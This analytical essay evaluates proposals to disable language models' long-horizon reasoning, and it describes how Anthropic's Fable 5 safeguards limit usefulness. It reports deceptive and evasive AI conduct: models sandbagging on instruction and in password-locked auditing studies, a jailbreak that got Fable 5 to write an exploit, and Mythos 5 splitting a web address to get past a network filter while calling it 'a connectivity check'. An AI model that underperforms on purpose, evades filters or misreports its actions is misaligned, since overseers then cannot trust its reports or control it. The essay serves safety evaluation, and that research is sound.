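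Mishra's main experiments show how much the format can matter. Mishra removed about an eighth of the heads in the two smallest models, choosing them by their effect on either the written reasoning or the final answer. With the first method, over 97% of answers kept a valid format. With the second, only 56% to 64% did, and accuracy was about 30 points lower. The second method fails because a chain of thought usually states the answer before it ends, so the model only has to copy it, and most heads seem not to matter. Testers make the same mistake if they supply a finished chain of thought and ask for the answer, because a model that can't reason will still pass.

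Perplexity doesn't reliably reveal this kind of damage. In one of Mishra's larger models, the pruned version that was better at predicting worked solutions scored 20 points lower on solving problems. With only three repetitions, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to take normal perplexity as proof that a model is intact. Testers should have the broadband company's model summarise real contracts and then grade the summaries.

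They should also test the limiter at several strengths. As Mishra removed more heads, accuracy stayed near its original level at first, then dropped steeply. A test at only one strength might fall on either side of that drop and misrepresent the method as a whole.

More worryingly, Mishra could not separate the parts that matter for reasoning from the parts that matter in general. Removing the neurons that seemed specific to reasoning harmed reasoning less than removing the most important neurons overall. Han and colleagues found much cleaner separation, but they tested single predictions in much larger models, while Mishra tested written mathematics in small ones. Anyone who claims to have disabled reasoning should therefore show this separation in the model they altered.

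### Reasoning without written steps

A limiter may stop a model from writing its steps while leaving it able to carry them out internally. AISI measures this latent ability by making the model answer competition mathematics problems immediately, then estimating how long a strong student would need for the hardest problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's estimate for that model as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. In December, AISI published a higher estimate of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with at most about 6 for the earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

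The two estimates differ, but both imply a seven- to ninefold increase. The model isn't necessarily doing forty minutes' worth of student reasoning in its activations, because it may recall a theorem that the student would have to derive. Latent reasoning also has limits, since OpenAI could still find mathematics problems that took GPT-6 Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Even so, a model like this would easily answer the router question if the company switched off its written thinking, and nobody could assume that it had stopped planning.

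AISI takes these measurements because people who oversee AI agents often rely on reading the chain of thought. Its report on the results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected. For a limiter, this trend means that a test based on written reasoning will miss more each year.

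Smaller models are far worse at latent reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Given a short text with three people's birth years, they could correctly complete "was born in the year of" for any of the three at least 99% of the time. A second task added three more people, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three. To give the year for one of these, a model had to find the matching person and then that person's year. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50% on the shortest version of this task.

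That result depends on how the models were trained, as *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows. In its task, a diagram shows several paths leading out from one starting point. The model sees the end of one path and must name the first point on it, which means tracing the path back one link at a time. Models trained only on the right answers traced a few links. The researchers then added a small component that had to predict each link from the model's activations during training. With that help, the models traced several times as many links, still without writing any of them down. A test that finds little latent reasoning therefore measures only what the model does now, and further training may bring out much more.

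The design of a model also affects how much it can do between written tokens. OpenAI found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of this that requires no test questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind first proposed the measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest sequence of dependent computations that never passes through something a person can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, that sequence can be no longer than one pass through the layers. If a design feeds activations from one pass directly into the next, the sequence can grow with the length of the text. The measure gives an upper limit on latent reasoning, so it can't show whether a limiter has reduced how much a model actually does.

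Testers should give each problem to the limited model twice, once with room to write out its steps and once with room for only the answer. If a limiter lowers the first score to the level of the second, it has probably stopped the model from using written steps. Only a fall in both scores suggests that the limiter has also weakened latent reasoning. Testers should also count dots and other filler as possible working space, since the models that traced paths did so while processing a row of added dots.

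### Underperforming on purpose

*Sandbagging* is when a model conceals what it can do during a test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A short instruction therefore produced a drop of about 16 points, comparable to the effects some researchers have reported for limiters. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

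There is less evidence that models underperform unprompted. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, AISI had seen models underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. A limiter could also make a model underperform without the model intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability may instead train a model to hide it.

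Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors can identify models that perform below their ability. One team prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading their answers, trying different prompts and examining their activations. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. It therefore classified only one of the five correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

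In a second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. This time they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

That ambiguity matters less to the broadband company's provider, which doesn't need to know why the model failed. If training on one example is enough to make the model plan well, the ability is still available. The provider can train the original model on the same example and compare the gains to judge how much of the improvement comes from learning the format of the test.

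Whether training restores hidden performance depends partly on the examples used. Taylor and colleagues found that training the models on tests where they were already doing their best did not restore hidden performance on other tests, and neither did training them not to refuse requests. In earlier experiments with password-locked models, however, unlocking one skill often unlocked others. A tester who wants to rule out hidden planning should therefore train the model on examples of planning. Even then, a model that had its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to unlock than these models, whose trainers had tied the underperformance to a password.

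### Why short questions miss planning

A multiple-choice question contains the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, so the model has to make only one choice. SCALPEL's measure of success is narrower still, since it compares only the probabilities of a right and a wrong word. An intruder, by contrast, has to decide what to find out, remember what has failed and notice when the plan no longer makes sense.

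A multiple-choice test can miss a large difference in ability between two models. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same starting score, 84.8%, on the multiple-choice test WMDP. But on Zero Energy, the better defended of AISI's simulated networks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two tests don't measure quite the same thing, because WMDP covers biology and chemistry as well as computing. Still, if a developer had somehow turned GPT-6 Astra into GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would have lost its ability to break into that network without any change in its WMDP score.

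METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses long tasks to measure what it calls a model's *time horizon*. Skilled people first carry out a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

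$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a model has a horizon of eight hours. It would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. If a limiter reduced the horizon to half an hour, the model would complete 33% of the one-hour tasks and 6% of the eight-hour ones. Measuring the horizon before and after would tell the provider much more than a single score, because it shows which lengths of task the limiter affects.

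A long task doesn't always require much planning, though. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives the example of following a thousand links, each of which points to the next. The model only has to remember where it is, and it can write that down. The paper contrasts this with *task modeling*, in which the model keeps a running summary that depends on every step so far and that no single word in the text records. The simplest example is counting a row of identical items. Long test suites mix this ability with many others, so a shorter time horizon could mean that the limiter has damaged the model's planning, its memory or its use of tools. Testers need some tasks that isolate each of these abilities.

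Searching a model's activations for plans is not yet a good substitute for testing it on long tasks. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports attempts to predict the next eight tokens of a model's chain of thought from its activations. The activations generally contained little information about later steps, except in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Models apparently form much of a plan as they write it. Testers who find no long plan in a limited model's activations might well have found none in the original model's either.

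### Small losses over fifty steps

Small losses of reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes a 50-step task with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. If a limiter lowers the probability per step to 0.95, the probability of completing the task falls to $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$.

Short tests can easily miss a four-point drop in accuracy per step. On 100 one-step questions, the original model would get about 99 right and the limited one about 95, a gap that could be due to chance. On 20 fifty-step tasks, the original would complete about 12 and the limited model one or two. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time drops from 69 steps to about 14.

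Outside tools can undo nearly all of this. Suppose a program checks every step, catches every error and lets the model try up to three times. The limited model now fails a step only if it gets it wrong three times in a row, which happens with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. Its chance of completing the task is

$$(1 - 0.05^3)^{50} \approx 0.99$$

With a good checking program, the model is now more reliable than the original was without help, and it needs about 53 attempts on average instead of 50. A test that gives the model no tools could therefore record a success rate of 8% for a model that will succeed 99% of the time when someone uses it with such a program.

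These figures assume that each step is equally hard, that an error in one step doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, and that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. They also assume that the checking program catches every error. If it catches only 80% of errors and the rest ruin the task, the chance of success is 59%. If it catches half, the chance is 27%. Programs are good at checking whether code runs or a password works, but much worse at checking whether a plan is sensible, so the benefit of checking will vary by task.

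The most important assumption is that each new try is independent of the last. A model that misunderstands a step may make the same mistake every time. If the limiter made 5% of steps impossible and left the others intact, the model would still average 95% per step. But retrying would not help, and its success on the whole task would stay at 8%. A limiter that causes consistent failures would be much harder to get round than one that causes occasional slips. Testers can tell the two apart by giving the model the same step many times and checking whether it fails every time or only sometimes. An intruder could still do the steps the model can't do himself, or give them to another model.

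### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A right answer may come from memory or a lucky guess, and one slip can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. Some researchers therefore grade the chain of thought separately from the answer. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) define the metric *Reasoning Capability Retention* (RCR) in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They want models that answer questions about pictures and personal profiles to forget some people without damaging the models' reasoning about others.

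To calculate RCR, a second language model reads each chain of thought about the people the model was meant to remember. It votes yes if the reasoning is valid and the evidence supports it, and no if any step is unsupported or invented. It does this three times, and the majority decides. With $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a yes in vote $j$ on chain $i$,

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[v_{i1} + v_{i2} + v_{i3} \ge 2\right]$$

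where the bracket counts as 1 if at least two votes are yes and 0 otherwise. If 80 of 100 chains pass, RCR is 0.8.

A companion metric, *Reasoning Information Leakage*, measures how often the chain reveals something the model was supposed to forget. It averages the share of chains that state the fact and the share that only imply it, such as by mentioning Tokyo when the forgotten fact is that someone lives in Japan. If 10% of chains state the fact and 30% only imply it, the score is 0.2.

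Li and colleagues want RCR to stay high everywhere. The broadband company's provider would want it high for the router question but low for long plans, so it should calculate RCR separately for each. It could also adapt the leakage metric by counting how often the next stage of an intrusion plan appears in the chain of thought but not in the final answer.

Comparing the chain with the answer helps identify what went wrong. A valid chain with a wrong answer suggests a slip, like the wrong total in the problem about sheep. A broken chain with a right answer suggests that the model remembered the answer or worked it out internally. In OpenAI's example of a chain unrelated to the answer, GPT-6 Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, which a judge would have marked as worthless, and then answered correctly.

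The judge can also be wrong. Three votes correct random errors, but the same model reading the same text will often repeat its mistakes. It may also overrate confident, well-organised prose, which a limited model can still write. People should check a sample of its verdicts, particularly on long plans, where one impossible step can be hard to spot.

### A minimum set of tests

Anyone who claims to have disabled a model's reasoning should run at least the following tests on both the original and the limited model. Every test should use the same version of the limiter at the same strength. Otherwise, a developer could report the loss of reasoning at a strong setting and the quality of language at a weak one.

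1. **Ordinary writing.** The model summarises contracts, translates replies and explains bills, and people grade the results. The testers also count answers that are unreadable or unfinished. This rules out broken output as the reason for low reasoning scores.
2. **Random damage of the same size.** The testers disable randomly chosen heads, or remove random directions, at least ten times. If this does as much harm as the limiter, the limiter has not targeted reasoning.
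3. **New problems of increasing length.** Each problem exists in versions with one step, four steps and so on up to about fifty, with details that have never been published. New details rule out recall. The range of lengths shows whether the limiter affects only long tasks or also the router question.
4. **Answers with and without written steps.** Low scores in both conditions rule out the possibility that the limiter has only changed what the model writes. Grading the chain of thought adds detail, but it can't replace this comparison.
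5. **Determined prompting.** The testers try many styles of prompt, include worked examples and allow a large computing budget. This rules out a limit that an ordinary customer could talk the model out of.
6. **Training on a few correct plans.** The testers fine-tune the limited model, and a similar model that never learned to plan, on the same examples. If the limited model improves much faster, it was hiding the ability, whether or not it was doing so on purpose.
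7. **Long tasks with tools.** The model works as an agent in a realistic setting, with a program that checks its steps and lets it try again. This rules out a limit that exists only in short questions, or that disappears as soon as the user has some help.

A limiter that fails the sixth test can still be useful on a model that customers reach only through the provider's website. If the provider publishes the weights, the limiter has to pass all seven tests.

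## Limits in deployed products and their cost to usefulness

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells the public a model that it considers dangerous without safeguards. It leaves the model's reasoning intact, checks each request, and has a weaker model answer the risky ones. In June 2026 it also briefly weakened the model's own answers on one subject without telling the user, which is closer to the proposal. Neither policy disables reasoning in general, but both show how a limit makes a model less useful to customers.

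### One model in two forms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only for vetted partners who defend critical software. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The difference is Fable 5's *classifiers*, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who build on the model get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

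Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

This arrangement limits what a customer can get from one request without removing anything from the model. If the classifier flags an intruder's request for an attack plan, Opus 4.8 handles it, but any request the classifier misses goes to Mythos 5. Anyone who stole the weights would also have Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by theft.

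The limit has held up fairly well against ordinary customers. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none before launch. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Soon after launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

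Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. One advantage of disabling reasoning is that it wouldn't require this kind of surveillance.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, can also do harm. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that, without safeguards, it could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known flaws in real software from a description of each, and it produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser in 8.8% of attempts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* therefore overstates the model's limits when it describes Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning needed for the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8's own safeguards cut the share of flaws it could reproduce to 1%, so the public is protected partly by the model's lower ability and partly by a second set of filters.

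### What the filters cost

Customers in some fields are affected far more than the 5% average suggests. The day after launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic had initially blocked almost all biology so that it could release the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

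On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. It beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.3 for Mythos 5. If the flagged tasks had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about 87%. It may have scored lower because the stronger model's advantage is greatest on tasks that look like hacking, or because changing models partway through a task hurts performance. With 89 tasks, chance may also explain some of the shortfall.

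Anthropic has kept this design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes two configurations of the same weights and reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same arrangement.

### Weaker answers without notice

At launch, Anthropic made an exception for requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing their chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic has since replaced the system card passage explaining this, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage listed three methods for weakening the answers: changing the prompt, steering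 vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights, such as low-rank adapters. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The current system card confirms the episode. Its list of changes records that Anthropic replaced the original safeguard, which a later passage describes as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

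So a developer has used, or at least prepared to use, steering and light retraining to make a commercial model less able. But the measure covered only one subject and applied only when a detector flagged it. Anthropic expected little effect on the model's other behaviour, according to the rest of the original passage, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's early prototypes of the limiter caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5 that were already in use. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic reports these effects in a discussion of the model's welfare, so they are only incidental evidence about its ability. Still, they suggest that even a limiter aimed at one subject can disrupt reasoning in ways its developer didn't intend.

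The policy drew fierce criticism, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" because it took away researchers' access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, warned that the limits would also hold back people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

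The research platform alphaXiv raised the most serious objection for science, as reported in Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. If a researcher relies on a secretly weakened answer and her experiment fails, she cannot tell whether the cause was a wrong idea, bad code or the weakened answer. If the model had refused, she would at least have known to look elsewhere.

Anthropic's original reason for the limit was that its model might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full the company's separate reason for keeping the limit secret. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false alarms, and the company could release it sooner.

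That argument is sound, but the secrecy that stops attackers from probing the limit also stops honest users from noticing a false alarm. Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Since then, it has sent these requests to an Opus model and let users see that it does so, as with the others.

A provider could avoid part of this objection by announcing a general limiter on reasoning once and applying it to everyone. But the provider could not easily mark the answers that the limiter had made worse. If the broadband company's model tells a customer that she can return her router until Friday, when the deadline is Tuesday, the reply looks just like a correct one. Refusing the question or handing it to another model would be more honest than confidently giving a wrong answer.

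### The same model with less reasoning

Customers can ask Fable 5 to reason less, though nobody sells a Claude model with its reasoning disabled. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 always reasons before it answers and has five effort levels, from low to max. Comparing scores across these levels is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much a general limiter would reduce a model's usefulness.

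Limiting reasoning reduces performance far more on some tasks than on others. FrontierCode is a set of 150 software tasks in which the model gets a real codebase and a description of a problem, then works alone until it has a fix. On Diamond, the harder part of the set, Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, according to Digital Applied (2026), which read the figures from Anthropic's chart. The score at low effort was less than two fifths of the score at max.

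The same model, Mythos 5, scored almost as well at low effort (98.3%) as at medium and above (99.8%) on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing competition for students. The difference amounts to about one of its 60 low-effort attempts, in which the model proved a special case and did not claim a full solution.

This pattern is more complicated than long tasks failing and shorter ones surviving, since an olympiad proof also takes many dependent steps. A defender of the proposal therefore can't simply treat it as the sign of a good limiter.

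The model could still do the proofs with less reasoning because they were well within its ability. The coding tasks were near its limit, where any loss of reasoning affects the results. This evidence suggests that reducing reasoning mainly hurts a model's performance on the tasks it finds hardest, whether or not they are long.

Low effort is also not ablation, for several reasons:

- The model still reasons a great deal. It used about 42,000 tokens per olympiad attempt at low effort, compared with about 100,000 at the second-highest level.
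- Each step is as good as before. The setting makes the model write less, much as steering can shorten a chain of thought, whereas a limiter would have to damage the steps or the plan that connects them.
- Latent reasoning is untouched.
- The user can turn the effort back up.

If a low effort setting removes three fifths of a model's score on difficult coding tasks but still leaves it able to prove olympiad theorems, a limiter strong enough to stop a forty-step intrusion would have to restrict reasoning much more. The comparison therefore probably understates how much usefulness such a limiter would remove.

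### How much work needs many steps

The cost to a particular customer depends on how much of its work needs long reasoning. If a share $q$ of requests is hard and the rest are easy, the average loss is

$$q\,d_{\text{hard}} + (1-q)\,d_{\text{easy}}$$

where each $d$ is the drop in the success rate. The effort settings give drops of about 19 points for difficult coding and 1.5 points for olympiad proofs. With these figures, a company that sends 5% hard requests would lose about 2.4 points on average, and one that sends 50% would lose over 10. Real requests are mostly easier than either test, so the figures only illustrate how much the mix matters.

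The share of requests blocked can badly understate the loss in usefulness, because long tasks are worth more. Suppose 1% of requests save two working days (960 minutes) each, and the other 99% save five minutes each. The 1% then accounts for about two thirds of all the time saved. In an extreme case from Anthropic's launch announcement, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 completed a code change in a day that would have taken a team over two months by hand. A limiter that allowed 99% of requests but blocked that one would have removed most of the value Stripe was paying for.

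Providers could measure $q$ directly. Anthropic's tool Clio extracts statistics from real conversations without exposing individual ones. Anthropic used it to study the emotional tone of Claude's replies in 40,000 conversations per model from its chat service and as many from its coding product. A provider could similarly count the dependent steps in each task and weight the tasks by the time they save, which would give a much better estimate than benchmark scores of how much usefulness a limiter removes. The broadband company could do the same with its customer-service logs, and would probably find very few requests that need more than a handful of steps.

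In a general-purpose assistant, a limiter on reasoning would affect every demanding task on every subject, whereas Anthropic's classifiers affected under 5% of sessions and the hidden safeguard about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the same commentary on the system card, defends the classifiers by arguing that without them Anthropic would not have released the model, and customers would have had Opus all the time instead of in 5% of sessions. A general limiter would give up most of the advantage customers get from having the new model instead of Opus.

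### The cheaper model

A large model with some of its reasoning disabled is worth deploying only if it has some advantage over a small model that never learned to plan a long intrusion. That advantage could be price, language quality or knowledge.

The smaller model is cheaper. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, twice as much as Opus 4.8. If a customer's question and the relevant help pages come to 1,500 tokens and the reply to 300, each reply costs 3 cents with Fable 5 and 1.5 cents with Opus 4.8. Models smaller than Opus usually cost even less. Disabling reasoning doesn't make a large model smaller, so each token costs the provider as much to produce as before.

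A limiter can save money by reducing the number of tokens. Customers pay for written reasoning at the output rate, so 2,000 tokens of thinking would add 10 cents to the Fable 5 reply. But the company can get much of that saving by using a low effort setting instead. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Axios that Fable 5's greater intelligence can lower the overall cost per task despite its price. That may be true of work that a weaker model would have to attempt several times, but a limiter would remove the ability that produces this saving.

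The scores for the large model and Opus 4.8 give some idea of what customers get for the extra money. The large model's scores are for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whichever Anthropic tested.

| Test | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond (difficult software tasks) | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 59.0% | 49.8% |
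| HealthBench (health questions) | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 99.8% | 96.7% |

Fable 5's greatest relative advantage is in difficult coding, and Anthropic says the lead grows as tasks become longer and more complex. A limiter would remove this advantage. At low effort, Fable 5 scores 11.5% on FrontierCode Diamond, which is lower than Opus 4.8's score at a high setting, and Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token.

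The better argument for a limited large model is that it knows more. The larger model scores nine points higher than the smaller one on Humanity's Last Exam, presumably in part because it remembers more facts, although the questions also require reasoning. Access to tools narrows the gap to under seven points. A company whose answers all come from its own help pages gains little from a model that remembers more. A company that answers unpredictable questions in dozens of languages, and can't always supply the right document, might gain enough to justify the price.

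It could also make sense for a provider that already runs a large model to offer a limited version of it. Anthropic serves Fable and Mythos from one set of weights, and a provider could similarly add a steering step for some customers without training or maintaining a second model.

The smaller model may have the dangerous ability too. When Anthropic tested other models on the exploit from the Amazon report, every one could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. That was a single exploit, not a long intrusion. But as small models improve, a company that wants one with no dangerous planning ability may have to accept an older or much smaller model with worse language and knowledge. As that happens, the case for limiting a large model gets stronger, provided the limit works.

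### Costs to safety

Limiting reasoning could make a model harder to supervise. If a limiter mainly stops the model from writing out its steps, the model could still reason latently, but overseers would have no chain of thought to read.

How much overseers lose when reasoning is disabled depends on how informative the chain of thought is, and it has been getting less informative. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret. In one case that Data Science Dojo reports from the system card, Mythos 5 split a web address into fragments to get past a network filter, but in its visible reasoning it called this "a connectivity check". Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Overseers would lose less by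 giving up the chain of thought now than a year ago, but even a misleading chain gives investigators a statement to compare with what the model did.

A model with less reasoning may also be worse at deciding what to refuse, and many of these decisions are difficult. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom, and that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse a pharmacologist who asks about venom, and may help a poisoner who avoids those words.

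The early biology classifier treated a schoolchild's question about protein as a risk, which shows how much crude judgement can reduce a product's usefulness. But Anthropic later made the classifier much more accurate by giving it more detailed rules and better training examples, and found that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. The classifier is a separate, smaller system, so a provider could disable the main model's reasoning without changing this layer of protection. Disabling reasoning would weaken the main model's own judgement, which matters most when the classifier misses something.

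More capable models do not always refuse more accurately. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. Its responses improved when the chat service's system prompt included safety instructions, so it could apply written rules when given them. *When Thinking Backfires* even suggests that reducing reasoning somewhat would be beneficial, though its evidence comes from only one set of harmful requests.

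The comparison between Claude models is weak evidence too, because the models differ in training as well as reasoning. Effort settings allow a better test, because they change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. A developer could give one model the same harmful and harmless requests at each effort level, including harmful plans split across several messages, and count the dangerous answers and needless refusals. If either kind of error rose as effort fell, a permanent limiter would probably cause more of them, and the provider would have to weigh those errors against the attacks it expected the limiter to prevent.
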